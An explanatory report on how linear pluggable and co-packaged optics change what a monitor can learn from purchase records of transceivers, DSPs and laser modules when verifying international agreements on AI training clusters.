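# How co-packaged and linear-drive optics change what procurement monitoring counts

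## What procurement monitoring is and how an optical link works

Procurement monitoring means inferring a hidden activity from the orders, sales, shipments and customs records of the equipment it needs. In artificial intelligence, the activity is usually training large models, and the equipment is a training cluster's accelerators (chips, mostly graphics processors or GPUs, that do the computation) and the network that connects them. A large cluster carries much of its internal traffic as light in glass fibre, so its builder has to buy a lot of optical equipment. Most of that equipment has been pluggable transceivers, small removable modules that turn electrical signals into light and back.

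Two newer designs change what the builder of a cluster buys. Linear-drive optics keep the removable module but drop the signal-processing chip inside it. Co-packaged optics eliminate the module by moving the parts that handle light into the same package as the switch chip, while separate laser modules supply the light. Anyone trying to find a hidden cluster by counting transceivers therefore needs to know which design it uses.

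### Why purchase records matter to an AI agreement

If several states agree to limit the training of advanced AI, each will want to check that the others comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this checking into two jobs. The first is to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules. The second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, which includes showing that nobody has a hidden data centre. The second job is harder because a state can pass every inspection of its declared sites and still cheat at a site the inspectors don't know about.

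Large computing facilities are harder to hide than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what an observer could see of facilities of different sizes, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator commonly used as the unit. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled chiller plants, which satellites can pick out. At 1,000, air-cooled chillers are more common, and these are harder to tell from the cooling equipment of other buildings. At 100, the whole facility fits into a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. Physical detection therefore becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if the owner makes no attempt to hide the site. If the owner does try to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The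 lower end of that range rests on a single analysis of public data, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Chip sales records cover smaller clusters than satellites can easily detect, but they identify the owner and not the location. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify the owners of many of these chips and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they use as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. That ceiling is high, at a hundred times the cluster size at which satellite detection starts to become difficult. The location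 is often unknown even for chips with a known owner. The facilities in Epoch AI's catalogue, which covers only large and visible ones, house 15% of the total.

Records of other purchases could narrow this gap. If a company's declared sites hold 10,000 accelerators and its orders of network equipment would serve 30,000, an inspector has a reason to ask questions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, two of which are of this kind. Customs analysts would look for a surge in a region's imports of GPUs "or other critical components" well beyond what its declared facilities need. Financial intelligence would rely on banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as they now report suspected money laundering. Both methods have known weaknesses. A state that makes its own chips or uses older ones has no imports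 to detect, and a buyer can hide behind shell companies.

*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the research organisation C4ADS, shows what such records look like in practice. C4ADS reviewed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted US-designed AI chips, worth about $1.7 million. The chips were often part of large orders covering many products and vendors, and the sellers were often regional resellers without an established licence to sell Nvidia products. Purchase records can also identify network hardware by model number. One contract, for a medical AI platform at Peking University, combined Dell and Huawei equipment with an Nvidia Quantum-2 QM9700 network switch. But public institutions left these contracts in government documents, and a state hiding purchases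 from its treaty partners would presumably leave fewer records. The 56 chips are also far fewer than a training cluster would need.

### How much weight researchers give this evidence

Procurement monitoring can't verify much on its own. Baker and colleagues propose six main layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient alone: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They list "Information from data center suppliers" among 15 supplementary mechanisms, a category for those that are highly limited in scope or that a violator could clearly evade even when inspectors carry them out well.

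They do see some value in making a violator go to that trouble. Their example is an underwater data centre. It would escape the satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and the builder's staff might talk. The same reasoning applies to purchase records, because a state that wants its orders to look innocent needs front companies, middlemen and false paperwork, and each adds people who know part of the scheme.

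Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that tracking AI chips from the factory onwards is preferable to searching for data centres. They think a state that already has the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 megawatts. Distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, might then let twenty such clusters do the work of one with 100,000 chips. Inspecting buildings would also waste effort, since most data centres contain no AI chips. The chip supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 relevant fabrication plants. They still recommend monitoring data-centre construction, because an agreement would likely benefit from both.

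Their case is strong, and it limits what optics could contribute. If inspectors could follow every accelerator from the factory to a monitored site, no one would need to count anything else. Koopmanschap and Barten add that, once new chips are under control, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only among the chips that existed when the agreement began. There are many of those. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. A second, independent trace would be useful for older stock, smuggled chips and the output of any plant closed to inspectors.

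Optical purchases might suggest that a cluster exists and roughly how large it is, but a monitor could not tell from them whether its owner is training a forbidden model or answering customers' queries. Tracking these purchases needs no cooperation from the state being monitored. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect methods of this kind to show the broad shape of a state's investments in computing and power, but to be of limited use for learning what its computers do.

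### The path of one bit

Following a bit from one accelerator to another in a different rack shows why a cluster needs so many optical parts. The bit might belong to a gradient, the correction that training applies to a model's parameters and that accelerators have to exchange repeatedly. The back-end network, also called the scale-out network, carries the bit between racks.

The bit first passes from the accelerator to a network card. In Nvidia's GB300 systems, the card gives each accelerator 800 gigabits per second of back-end bandwidth. The card divides the traffic into lanes, each carrying one stream of data in one direction, today at 100 or 200 gigabits per second. A port bundles several lanes, so four 200-gigabit lanes make up an 800-gigabit port. Within a lane, the bits travel as a series of voltage steps. The common code, PAM4, uses four voltage levels, so each step represents two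 bits and a 200-gigabit lane makes roughly 100 billion steps per second.

The signal now crosses the circuit board from the chip to a metal cage at the edge of the machine. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) puts the usual distance at 15 to 30 centimetres. The signal arrives distorted because copper weakens high frequencies more than low ones, neighbouring lines interfere with each other, and every connector reflects a little of the signal.

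In the cage sits the pluggable transceiver, and there the bit goes through four components:

- The digital signal processor (DSP) recovers the four levels and the timing from the smeared signal and sends out a clean copy.
- The driver amplifies that copy to the voltage that the modulator needs.
- The laser supplies light. In the designs that matter most here it shines steadily and carries no data of its own.
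- The modulator varies the brightness of that light in step with the voltage, and so writes the data onto it.

*Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of modulator suited to very dense equipment, a silicon ring with a radius of 6 to 12 micrometres beside a straight light channel. Light builds up in the ring when one trip round it comes to a whole number of wave cycles. A small voltage shifts the wavelength at which this happens, which brightens or dims the light that continues along the channel.

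The light leaves the module and enters the fibre. Over links of 100 metres to 2 kilometres, fibre and connectors together lose 4 to 6 decibels by the standards that Huang and colleagues cite, so between a quarter and two-fifths of the optical power arrives. A second transceiver, plugged into a switch, then reverses the process. A photodetector turns the light into a weak current, an amplifier turns the current into a usable voltage, and another DSP cleans up the signal before it crosses the board to the switch chip. Engineers call the driver, modulator, photodetector and receiving amplifier together the optical engine. The laser is a separate item, even where it shares a housing with the engine.

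The switch reads where the data should go and sends it out through another port, where a third transceiver turns it into light again. How often this happens depends on the size of the network. A single switch with *k* ports can join at most *k* accelerators. To connect more, builders arrange switches in layers, or tiers. In a two-tier network each lower switch uses half its ports for accelerators and half for links to the upper switches. Every upper switch has one link to each lower switch, so there can be *k* lower switches, each with *k*/2 accelerators. The general formula, which Patel and colleagues give, is

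N = 2 × (*k*/2)^*L*

where N is the largest number of accelerators and *L* the number of tiers. With 128 ports per switch, two tiers serve 8,192 accelerators. With 512 ports they serve 131,072. The QM9700 from the Peking University contract has only 32 ports at 800 gigabits, and at that speed two tiers of it would stop at 512 accelerators and three at 8,192.

In a two-tier network, a bit traveling between accelerators under different lower switches crosses four links. If all four are optical, it passes through eight transceivers. With a third tier, the longest route has six links and twelve transceivers.

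### Why copper gives out

Optical links cost more and use more power than copper ones, so builders avoid them where they can, and mostly succeed inside a rack. The scale-up network connects a small group of accelerators so that they can share memory. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, this network runs on copper and gives each accelerator 7,200 gigabits per second, nine times its share of the back-end network. Patel and colleagues think pluggable transceivers for this traffic would cost too much and use too much power. They would also add delay, and the front of the machine might not have room for them.

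At 200 gigabits per lane, a copper cable works over two metres at best. That covers one rack, perhaps two, which is why Nvidia packs 72 accelerators into a single rack despite the heavy demands on cooling and power delivery. A cluster of about 18,000 accelerators fills some 256 such racks, which cannot all sit within two metres of one another. Slower lanes would reach further over copper, but a builder would need more of them, and space along the edge of chips and switches is already scarce. Huang and colleagues give the range of back-end links as one metre to two kilometres, most of which only fibre can cover.

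As a data centre shrinks, its need for optics therefore falls more gradually than its visible signs, which is useful to a monitor. The cooling plant of a small enough site looks like that of any other building. But a hidden cluster of 5,000 accelerators would still fill about 70 Nvidia-type racks, and the links between most of those racks would have to be optical. A single rack needs no optics to connect its own accelerators, so a site that small would leave no trace in optics purchases.

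### What makes an item worth counting

The United Nations' scientific advisers, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), favour computing hardware as the point at which to verify an agreement partly because large-scale AI cannot do without it and partly because it is physical and bulky, unlike data and algorithms. For a single component one can be more exact. It makes a good indicator of an undeclared cluster if it meets four criteria:

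1. It is specific to AI clusters, so that a purchase means something.
2. Its number scales predictably with the number of accelerators.
3. It has few sellers, so that a monitor can hope to see most of the sales.
4. It is hard to replace with something else and hard to stockpile in advance.

Accelerators do well on the first three, though a state can certainly hoard them. The conventional transceiver has a more mixed record.

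Transceiver purchases are not specific to AI. Telecommunications companies, energy providers and ordinary cloud services also depend on transceivers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) points out. A monitor could presumably exclude many of these purchases by counting only the fastest modules, but large cloud companies buy those too. The problem is worst for small clusters, because an order that would equip 5,000 accelerators is easy to miss among those of a big telecoms operator.

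The number of optical modules tracks the size of a cluster fairly well, because the number of ports and tiers determines how many links a full-speed network needs. A two-tier example from Patel and colleagues comes to two and a half modules per accelerator, though other designs have different ratios. A determined violator could still build a network that runs below full speed. Scher and Thiergart review training methods in which groups of accelerators exchange updates a hundred times less often, and others that compress each update about a hundredfold. They expect that combining the two could cut communication between groups by a factor of 10,000. Much of the evidence comes from small models or from fine-tuning, so the figure is rough. But an owner who accepted slower or less efficient training could buy fewer optics than the usual ratio implies, and a monitor who relied on that ratio would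 then underestimate the size of the cluster.

Fairly few companies sell high-speed transceivers. Two Chinese firms, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, supply most of those in American data centres, and Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America’s multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's data-centre transceivers at roughly two-thirds by unit. This concentration helps a monitor that can get the firms' order books. Chinese authorities probably could, but an American agency that suspects a hidden cluster in China could not count on doing so.

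The transceiver does worst on the fourth criterion. Modules follow common standards for shape and signalling, so customers can generally choose a transceiver maker regardless of who made the switch, and a technician can swap one by hand. Nothing ties a module to a particular cluster. A state that expected an agreement could buy modules for several clusters in advance and store them, though its next generation of switches might need faster ones.

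### Whether anyone has proposed counting optics

No published proposal counts optical transceivers or lasers to find undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements into categories such as chip production tracking, chip location registries, financial intelligence, satellite surveillance and power monitoring. None of the categories concerns optical parts. The draft treaty comes close, because its definition of AI hardware includes networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. But according to its commentary on supply chains, the sales records it would collect are mainly those of chip makers, chip distributors and companies that build servers and racks.

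Other proposals are compatible with the idea but do not discuss it. Baker and colleagues note that data centres have many specialised components besides AI chips, but do not examine which ones a monitor should track. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* (AML is short for anti-money-laundering) suggests combining company registers, customs data, building permits, electricity use and job advertisements to find rogue data centres. It lists imports and exports of server equipment and the splitting of orders between companies among the things to track, though its author calls the idea "very raw".

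When verification researchers do write about the links between chips, they mostly want to restrict or record the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest capping the bandwidth between groups of chips at about one megabit per second, which is enough to transmit a model's text output but far too little for ordinary training. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on real accelerators in support of such caps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes capturing and timestamping everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that its owner can later show that the declared work accounts for the traffic. All three approaches assume that the site has already been found.

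Governments have also begun to take an interest in who makes transceivers. Techstrong IT's *Trump Administration Weighs Ban on Chinese Data Center Equipment* reports that US officials worry compromised Chinese networking equipment in data centres could let an adversary steal data or disrupt AI services.

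## What linear-drive optics remove from a transceiver

Linear-drive optics, which the industry calls linear pluggable optics (LPO), do without the digital signal processor (DSP) found in a conventional transceiver. Patel and colleagues attribute about half of a conventional transceiver's power and 20 to 30% of its parts cost to this chip. They estimate that the DSPs in a two-tier back-end network joining about 18,000 accelerators draw 480 kilowatts.

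### What the DSP does

At 200 gigabits per second per lane, each voltage step lasts about ten picoseconds, and the copper leading to the module spreads each step into its neighbours. The DSP first equalises the signal by boosting the high frequencies that the copper weakened and subtracting the traces of earlier steps. No separate wire carries a clock, so the DSP also works out the timing from the signal itself. It can then sample each step at the right moment, decide which of the four levels it represents, and send out a fresh step on a clean clock. Engineers call this last operation retiming, and they call a module with a full DSP a retimed module.

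Retiming stops distortion from building up along the link, because the DSP restores any level that has drifted only slightly. If a level drifts so far that the DSP restores it to the wrong one, the error continues down the link. The host, which is the switch or network card that the module plugs into, can correct such errors instead of the module, as it does for the retimed 800-gigabit (800G) module described in a Cisco data sheet (2025).

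Hosts also process signals. In the presentation *Architectural Trends in Optical Interconnects for the AI Scale-Up Fabric*, Alavirad (2026), an architect at Dell, counts four DSPs or retimers on an ordinary link, one in each host and one in each module. A fully linear link keeps only the two in the hosts.

### How a link works without it

The module keeps its laser, driver, modulator, photodetector and receiving amplifier. Semtech's *AI Data Center Basics* (2026) describes a simple analogue filter ahead of the driver, which takes over a little of the equalising, and sometimes a second filter on the receiving side. None of these parts recovers a clock or resolves the signal into discrete levels, so nothing regenerates the signal between the two host chips.

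The host's equalisers must therefore correct for the limited bandwidth and nonlinear behaviour of the optical parts as well as losses and crosstalk on the circuit board, according to *Performance Optimization of Short Reach Optical Interconnects based on Direct Detection* (2026). Nonlinear behaviour matters because the signal's four levels have to stay evenly spaced. If an amplifier compresses the upper levels, the host can no longer distinguish them reliably. Linear modules therefore need drivers and amplifiers whose output closely follows their input, hence the name.

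The host's extra work in a linear system takes power. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) projects that the host's input and output circuits will use 4.5 to 6 picojoules per bit, or 3.6 to 4.8 watts at 800G.

Linear links also make more bit errors, which shortens their range. *Nonlinear pluggable optics* (2026) adds that they must use wavelengths around 1310 nanometres, where fibre spreads the pulses least. These limits are often tolerable inside a cluster. Skylane Optics' *OSFP-800GB-2XDR4-LPO-C-SKY* (2026), the data sheet for a linear 800G module, gives a reach of 500 metres, the same as Cisco's retimed module.

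### The half-retimed compromise

Some modules keep the DSP for outgoing data and drop it for incoming data. Ramachandra and Rezaie's *Linear Pluggable Optics* calls this design linear receive optics (LRO), and others call it a retimed transmitter with a linear receiver (RTLR). The DSP fully cleans up the outgoing signal before it becomes light, so the light can meet the ordinary Ethernet standards, which makes it easier to combine modules from different makers. The module converts incoming light to a voltage and sends it to the host without regenerating the signal.

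In a link between two half-retimed modules, data in either direction passes through one module DSP instead of two. The saving is smaller than with a linear module, but the design requires less of the host. OIF, an industry body that writes interoperability agreements for optical networking, published one for half-retimed links at 100 gigabits per lane in late 2025.

### Power with and without the chip

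Most power figures come from companies with a commercial interest. Axiom (2026), which sells modules, measured a linear and a retimed 800G module in its own laboratory. Semtech makes analogue chips for linear modules, and its figure for a linear module at 1.6 terabits per second (1.6T) is a target for the next generation, reported in *Semtech sets 200G LPO targets for data centre links* (Mitchell, 2026). The lowest figure is a claim by the equipment maker Adtran, which Converge Digest reported in March 2026.

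| Speed | Source and kind of figure | Full DSP | Half-retimed | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800G | Axiom, laboratory average | 16 W | – | 8 W |
| 800G | Cisco, data-sheet maximum | 17 W | – | – |
| 800G | Converge Digest, Adtran's claim | – | – | 0.8 W |
| 1.6T | Semtech, current modules and linear target | 23–25 W | 16 W | 10 W |
| 1.6T | Mitchell, Semtech's next generation | 20 W | 14–15 W | – |
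| 1.6T | Ramachandra and Rezaie, early designs | over 30 W | under 20 W | – |

A power saving of about half per module looks reliable at 800G, since Axiom's measurement matches Cisco's claim for its own product. The saving over the whole link is smaller, around 30% of the combined power of module and host by Axiom's rule of thumb, because the host still has to process the signal. Adtran's 0.8 watts is a tenth of Axiom's linear figure, but neither module has a DSP, so removing it can't explain the difference. Adtran uses its own low-power electronics and a different kind of laser, a VCSEL, which the data signal can drive directly.

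### Specifications and products

Makers of linear modules needed to agree on how much distortion each part of the link may add. The LPO MSA, a group of companies that writes shared specifications, completed its first in March 2025. Lightwave's *LPO MSA releases Linear Pluggable Optical Modules specification* (2025) reports that the specification covers lanes of 100 gigabits per second and links of up to 800G, and sets requirements for switches and network cards as well as modules. Member companies validated it by testing their products together. OIF (2025) announced an agreement on the electrical side that September. Converge Digest's *ECOC25* (2025) reports that the LPO MSA released a second specification the same month, for 400G links that send four wavelengths through one pair of fibres.

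Work on 200 gigabits per lane, the speed an eight-lane 1.6T module needs, is less advanced. OIF began its project for linear links at this speed in May 2024, according to Converge Digest's *OIF advances CEI-224G-Linear project*. OIF's *Implementation Agreements* list, whose newest entry dates from May 2026, includes no finished agreement from that project. In August 2026 Semtech still described the standards as emerging, though mature enough for companies to plan deployments.

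Manufacturers have not waited for the standard to show linear modules. The Chinese transceiver maker Eoptolink demonstrated one with 200-gigabit lanes in 2024, and Linktel Technologies (2026) promoted a 1.6T version at an industry summit in October 2026. Ramachandra and Rezaie cite the analyst firm Cignal AI, which observed that every company it spoke to that showed a 1.6T linear module at the 2025 OFC conference also showed half-retimed designs. The makers were evidently unsure that hosts could handle fully linear links at that speed.

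Large equipment makers now sell linear-drive modules at 800G. In February, Cisco (2026) announced one for its N9000 and 8000 systems, due to ship during the year. Cisco claims that the module uses 50% less power than a retimed one and that customers can cut total switch power by 30%. Adtran's module fits the same kind of cage and follows the LPO MSA specification. Linear modules are still a small part of the market.

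### What each kind of count would find

A linear module fits the same cage as a retimed one, and an optical link still needs a module at each end, so switching a network from retimed to linear optics does not change the number of modules. A monitor who counts modules can ignore the difference if the records include both kinds.

Denser modules could distort this count more. The XPO design, which the switch maker Arista leads, puts 64 lanes of 200 gigabits per second into one module. One XPO module replaces eight of today's common OSFP modules, according to ServerNews' *Пропускная способность оптических модулей XPO вырастет вдвое* (2026). In October, Cisco and Nvidia announced plans for another dense module, with a capacity of up to 12.8 terabits per second (Cisco, 2026). A monitor would get a better count by converting every order into lanes or total bandwidth, which requires knowing the module's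 model.

Counting DSPs might have seemed a better idea than counting modules. In their presentation, Nowell and Roberts (2026), in *400G, 800G, and Terabit Pluggable Optics*, note that the DSP in an 800G module uses an advanced chip-making process, so presumably fewer firms can produce it than can assemble a module. But a count of these chips now depends on the design of each link:

- Two retimed modules contain two DSPs.
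- Two half-retimed modules also contain two, though each chip does less.
- A linear module facing a retimed one leaves one DSP.
- Two linear modules leave none.

Procurement monitors can't count the processing circuits in the hosts in place of the chips removed from the transceivers, because those circuits are part of the switch chip or network card and nobody orders them separately.

Even partial adoption would distort the result. Alavirad expects linear modules to start at the network card, which has a short, clean path to its module, while the switch keeps retimed ones. The two-tier cluster of Patel and colleagues has 18,432 modules of 800G, one per accelerator, and 27,648 of 1.6T. If only the 800G modules became linear, the number of DSPs would fall from 46,080 to 27,648, and a monitor using the old ratio would underestimate the cluster's size by 40%. In a fully linear network, the DSP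 count would be zero regardless of the cluster's size. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 seems to come close to this. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that its 384 accelerators need 6,912 linear transceivers of 400G, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the same number but rates them at 800G.

Semtech, MACOM and Marvell supply the drivers and amplifiers that linear modules use. Retimed modules also need drivers and amplifiers, either as separate chips or in one package with the DSP. A monitor that added driver and amplifier sales to DSP sales to include linear modules would therefore count some modules twice, unless the suppliers said which parts went into which design.

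Removing the DSP also makes it harder to infer a module's speed from indirect evidence such as its power rating. Retimed modules generally use more power at higher speeds, about 16 watts at 800G and 23 to 25 watts at 1.6T. At Semtech's 10-watt target, a 1.6T linear module would use less power than an 800G retimed module. Anyone who estimated a network's capacity from the power ratings of its optics would then wrongly conclude that the linear module was slower.

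Price is affected less, but it matters more because an invoice or customs entry may give only a quantity and a value. If the DSP makes up 20 to 30% of the parts cost, removing it should lower the price by a similar share at most, other things being equal. That would make neighbouring speeds harder to tell apart by price, but not impossible. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) forecasts a far larger fall for 800G modules, from $3.50 per gigabit per second to about $0.05 for linear ones in volume. Removing one chip can't explain that fall, which would take the price of a module from $2,800 to about $40. A monitor should probably not base price thresholds on that forecast, but will need to revise any threshold set for retimed modules.

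### Whether the link to the host leaves a trace

A retimed module works in almost any host that follows the standards, but a linear module depends on how well the host's circuits equalise the signal. Bill Gartner, who runs Cisco's optics business, said in Network World's *Cisco* (2026) that his company could not promise that its linear module, or anyone else's, would work in every host. It needs "some pairwise testing", and the module at the other end of the link has to be linear too. Alavirad's network-card design instead pairs a linear module with a retimed one, and the system vendor makes sure they work together by selling the optics, cards and servers as a bundle.

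This dependence could help a monitor. Cisco's product list in the presentation by Nowell and Roberts includes both an OSFP-800G-DR8P and an OSFP-L800G-DR8P, and the L apparently marks the linear version. An order that gives the product code would therefore show which design the buyer chose. Cisco also publishes a matrix of which modules work in which of its systems, so an order for a linear module may suggest what switches the buyer has. Skylane, a separate company, sells its linear module as "Cisco compatible" and gives each unit its own serial number. If sellers kept the serial numbers with their sales records, an inspector who found a module could trace it to its first buyer.

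Most of this also exists for retimed modules, which have product codes and a place in Cisco's matrix. The matrix lists equipment, not customers, so it can only help interpret an order that the monitor has already found. Linear optics add the testing. Cisco (2026) says it qualifies its optics on other companies' hosts as well as its own. A buyer who wanted a combination that no vendor had tested would have to ask a vendor for help or test it privately, and asking would reveal to the vendor's engineers which hardware the buyer meant to connect.

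That trace is likely to weaken as the technology matures. The LPO MSA specification is meant to let modules and hosts from different makers work together, which reduces the need for special tests. Ramachandra and Rezaie note that Juniper's QFX switches already accept linear modules without hardware changes. A state could also buy complete systems from a vendor that has already done the matching, or rely on a domestic company that makes both the switches and the optics. If it relied on a domestic company, the test records would stay inside the suspected country.

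Linear modules are somewhat harder to stockpile, however. A state can store retimed modules and decide later which switches to use them in. With linear modules, it has to choose suitable switches first or risk some of the stock not working reliably in the switches it eventually gets.

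## What co-packaged optics move into the switch

A switch with co-packaged optics (CPO) ships with its optics inside, and its owner plugs bare optical fibre into the front. Nobody orders a transceiver for that end of the link, so a monitor has none to count. But the lasers and some of the fibre remain separate parts, and the far end of the link may still need a transceiver. How much a monitor can still see depends on how the switch is built.

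Nvidia's Quantum-X Photonics Q3450 switch is a convenient example because it has a pluggable counterpart, the Q3400. Both run InfiniBand, a network protocol common in AI clusters, and both have 144 ports of 800G, or 115.2 terabits per second in total. According to Nvidia's user manual for the family, they differ at the front panel. The Q3400 has 72 cages, each for a 1.6T transceiver that serves two ports, while the Q3450 has fibre connectors in place of the cages.

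### From the laser to the front panel

The Q3450 has four switch chips, each with a capacity of 28.8 terabits per second. According to Nvidia's *How Industry Collaboration Fosters NVIDIA Co-Packaged Optics*, six small optical sub-assemblies plug into the package of each chip. Each sub-assembly contains three optical engines, for a total of 18 per chip and 72 in the switch. Each engine sends and receives 1.6 terabits per second at the same time, over eight lanes of 200 gigabits per second in each direction.

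Each engine is a stack of two chips, which the chipmaker TSMC bonds together. The optical chip holds the modulators and photodetectors, and the electronic chip holds the drivers and receiving amplifiers. The engine has no DSP because the signal crosses only a few millimetres between it and the switch chip. According to Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, a signal at this speed loses up to 22 decibels (over 99% of its power) on its way to a pluggable transceiver and about 4 decibels (60%) on its way to a co-packaged engine.

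The light starts at the front panel, in one of 18 external laser source (ELS) modules. Each module holds eight lasers. From there the light takes this route:

1. A fibre carries the light of one laser from the module back into the chassis and to an engine. Every engine has two such fibres.
2. The engine divides the light from each fibre among four lanes.
3. In each lane, a silicon ring modulator writes 200 gigabits per second onto the light.
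4. A separate fibre for each lane leads forward to the front panel and ends in an MPO, a connector that joins a row of fibres at once.
5. The owner's cable takes the light on to the next machine.

Incoming light enters through the same connectors and travels along eight more fibres to the engine's photodetectors.

An engine therefore has 18 fibres. That comes to 324 optical connections per switch chip, of which 288 carry data and 36 bring in laser light, the same totals as in *Nvidia reveals plan to scale AI 'factories' with co-packaged optics* (2025). The whole switch has four times as many connections. It has as many lasers as ports, 144 of each, because each laser feeds four lanes and four lanes make up an 800G port.

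In its manual, Nvidia pairs each laser with one MPO connector. Patel and colleagues describe a different layout, in which the four lanes of every port go to four different switch chips. The light of one laser would then leave through four different connectors, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description. Nvidia also gives the number of connectors as 72 in one chapter of the manual and 144 in others. These discrepancies don't affect a count of lasers, but a count of fibre cables could be wrong by a factor of two.

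### Why the lasers stay outside

The industry has mostly decided against building the lasers into the engine, although doing so would save fibre and waste less light. Patel and colleagues give three reasons. Heat harms lasers, and the engine sits beside the switch chip, the hottest part of the machine. Lasers are also among the parts most likely to fail, and a failed laser inside an engine could put the whole package out of use. Finally, lasers on the same chip as the modulators typically have trouble producing enough light.

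Lasers at the front panel can stay at a steadier temperature, which slows their ageing and keeps their wavelength from drifting. Drift matters a great deal with ring modulators because a ring works only on a very narrow band of wavelengths. According to Patel and colleagues, a mismatch of 0.1 nanometres is enough to ruin the modulation, and a ring drifts that far if its own temperature changes by less than two degrees. The engine uses small heaters to hold its rings at the right wavelength, and a drifting laser would make this harder.

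Because the lasers sit away from the optical engine, some of their light is lost at each connector, at the entrance to the engine and in the modulator. In an example from Patel and colleagues, each external laser has to emit 24.5 dBm, or about 280 milliwatts, to make up for this. More powerful lasers run hotter and age faster, which offsets part of the design's benefit. The lasers and their coolers use about 70% of the module's power. Nvidia puts all 144 lasers in the Q3450 in Class 4, the highest hazard class.

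A technician can replace an ELS module while the switch is running. Nvidia's procedure requires a special extraction tool, a cleaning kit and a camera to inspect the fibre ends, and the slot can stay empty for no more than 30 minutes. But elsewhere in the same manual, Nvidia tells customers not to remove or replace the modules themselves, to contact its service representative, and to use only modules it has approved. Among the newer Spectrum switches, early engineering samples are the only ones on which Nvidia restricts the job to its own support engineers.

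If customers follow these rules, they will call Nvidia whenever a laser module fails, whereas they can replace a failed transceiver themselves with a spare from any of several makers. A state with a hidden cluster would presumably buy spare laser modules along with the switches, or find a way to fit another company's. The rule on approved modules is an instruction to customers, so the switch might still accept a substitute.

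Laser modules could also be miscounted as transceivers. Nvidia's *A New Era in Data Center Networking* describes them as pluggable OSFP modules, the format of most fast transceivers, so a monitor who searched shipping records for OSFP modules might count 18 laser modules as 18 transceivers. In the manuals, Nvidia calls the laser module's connector ELSFP.

### Spectrum-X Photonics and Broadcom's switches

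Nvidia's second co-packaged line, Spectrum-X Photonics, uses Ethernet, the most widely used network protocol. Nvidia's manual for the series describes two models. The SN6810 contains one Spectrum-6 switch chip with a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second. The SN6800 contains four of these chips, and fibres inside the box distribute each port's lanes among the four chips.

The engines are larger than the Q3450's, at 3.2T each, and Nvidia solders them down. Thirty-two serve each switch chip. A soldered engine is hard to replace if it fails, so Nvidia adds four spares, which is why Patel and colleagues count 36. The fibres attach through a detachable connector.

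The lasers come in the same ELS module as before, with 16 modules in the SN6810 and 64 in the SN6800, so one module serves eight 800G ports in all three Nvidia switches. A monitor who learned how many ELS modules went into Nvidia's switches in a year could multiply by eight to get the number of ports, without knowing which models Nvidia had built. If the count included modules sold as spares, the result would be somewhat too high.

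Broadcom, the largest rival in switch chips, has shipped co-packaged switches for longer. Its first, Humboldt, was partly a proof of concept and used optics for only half of its 25.6 terabits per second of capacity. The second, Bailly, is fully optical, and its successor, Davisson, has twice the capacity.

| Switch | Capacity (terabits per second) | Switch chips | Optical engines | ELS modules | Lasers |
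|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Q3450 | 115.2 | 4 | 72 of 1.6T | 18 | 144 |
| Nvidia SN6810 | 102.4 | 1 | 32 of 3.2T, plus 4 spare | 16 | 128 |
| Nvidia SN6800 | 409.6 | 4 | 128 of 3.2T, plus 16 spare | 64 | 512 |
| Broadcom Bailly | 51.2 | 1 | 8 of 6.4T | – | – |
| Broadcom Davisson | 102.4 | 1 | 16 of 6.4T | – | – |

Broadcom also keeps its lasers in separate modules, but Nvidia's ratio of one module to eight ports doesn't apply to them. Bailly uses FR links, in which four wavelengths share a fibre, so it needs lasers at four different wavelengths. Nvidia's switches use DR links, in which each lane has its own fibre and all lanes use a single wavelength near 1310 nanometres. Patel and colleagues expect the generation after Bailly to use DR as well, which would at least make the two companies' lasers more alike.

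A monitor can infer little about a network's size from the number of engines without knowing the switch model. Davisson and the SN6810 have the same capacity, but one has 16 engines and the other 36. Patel and colleagues expect later versions of Nvidia's Quantum switch to have 36 engines of 3.2T instead of 72 of 1.6T. A monitor who counted engines would then see the total fall by half while the network stayed the same size. Lanes are the safer unit to count, as they are with dense pluggable modules.

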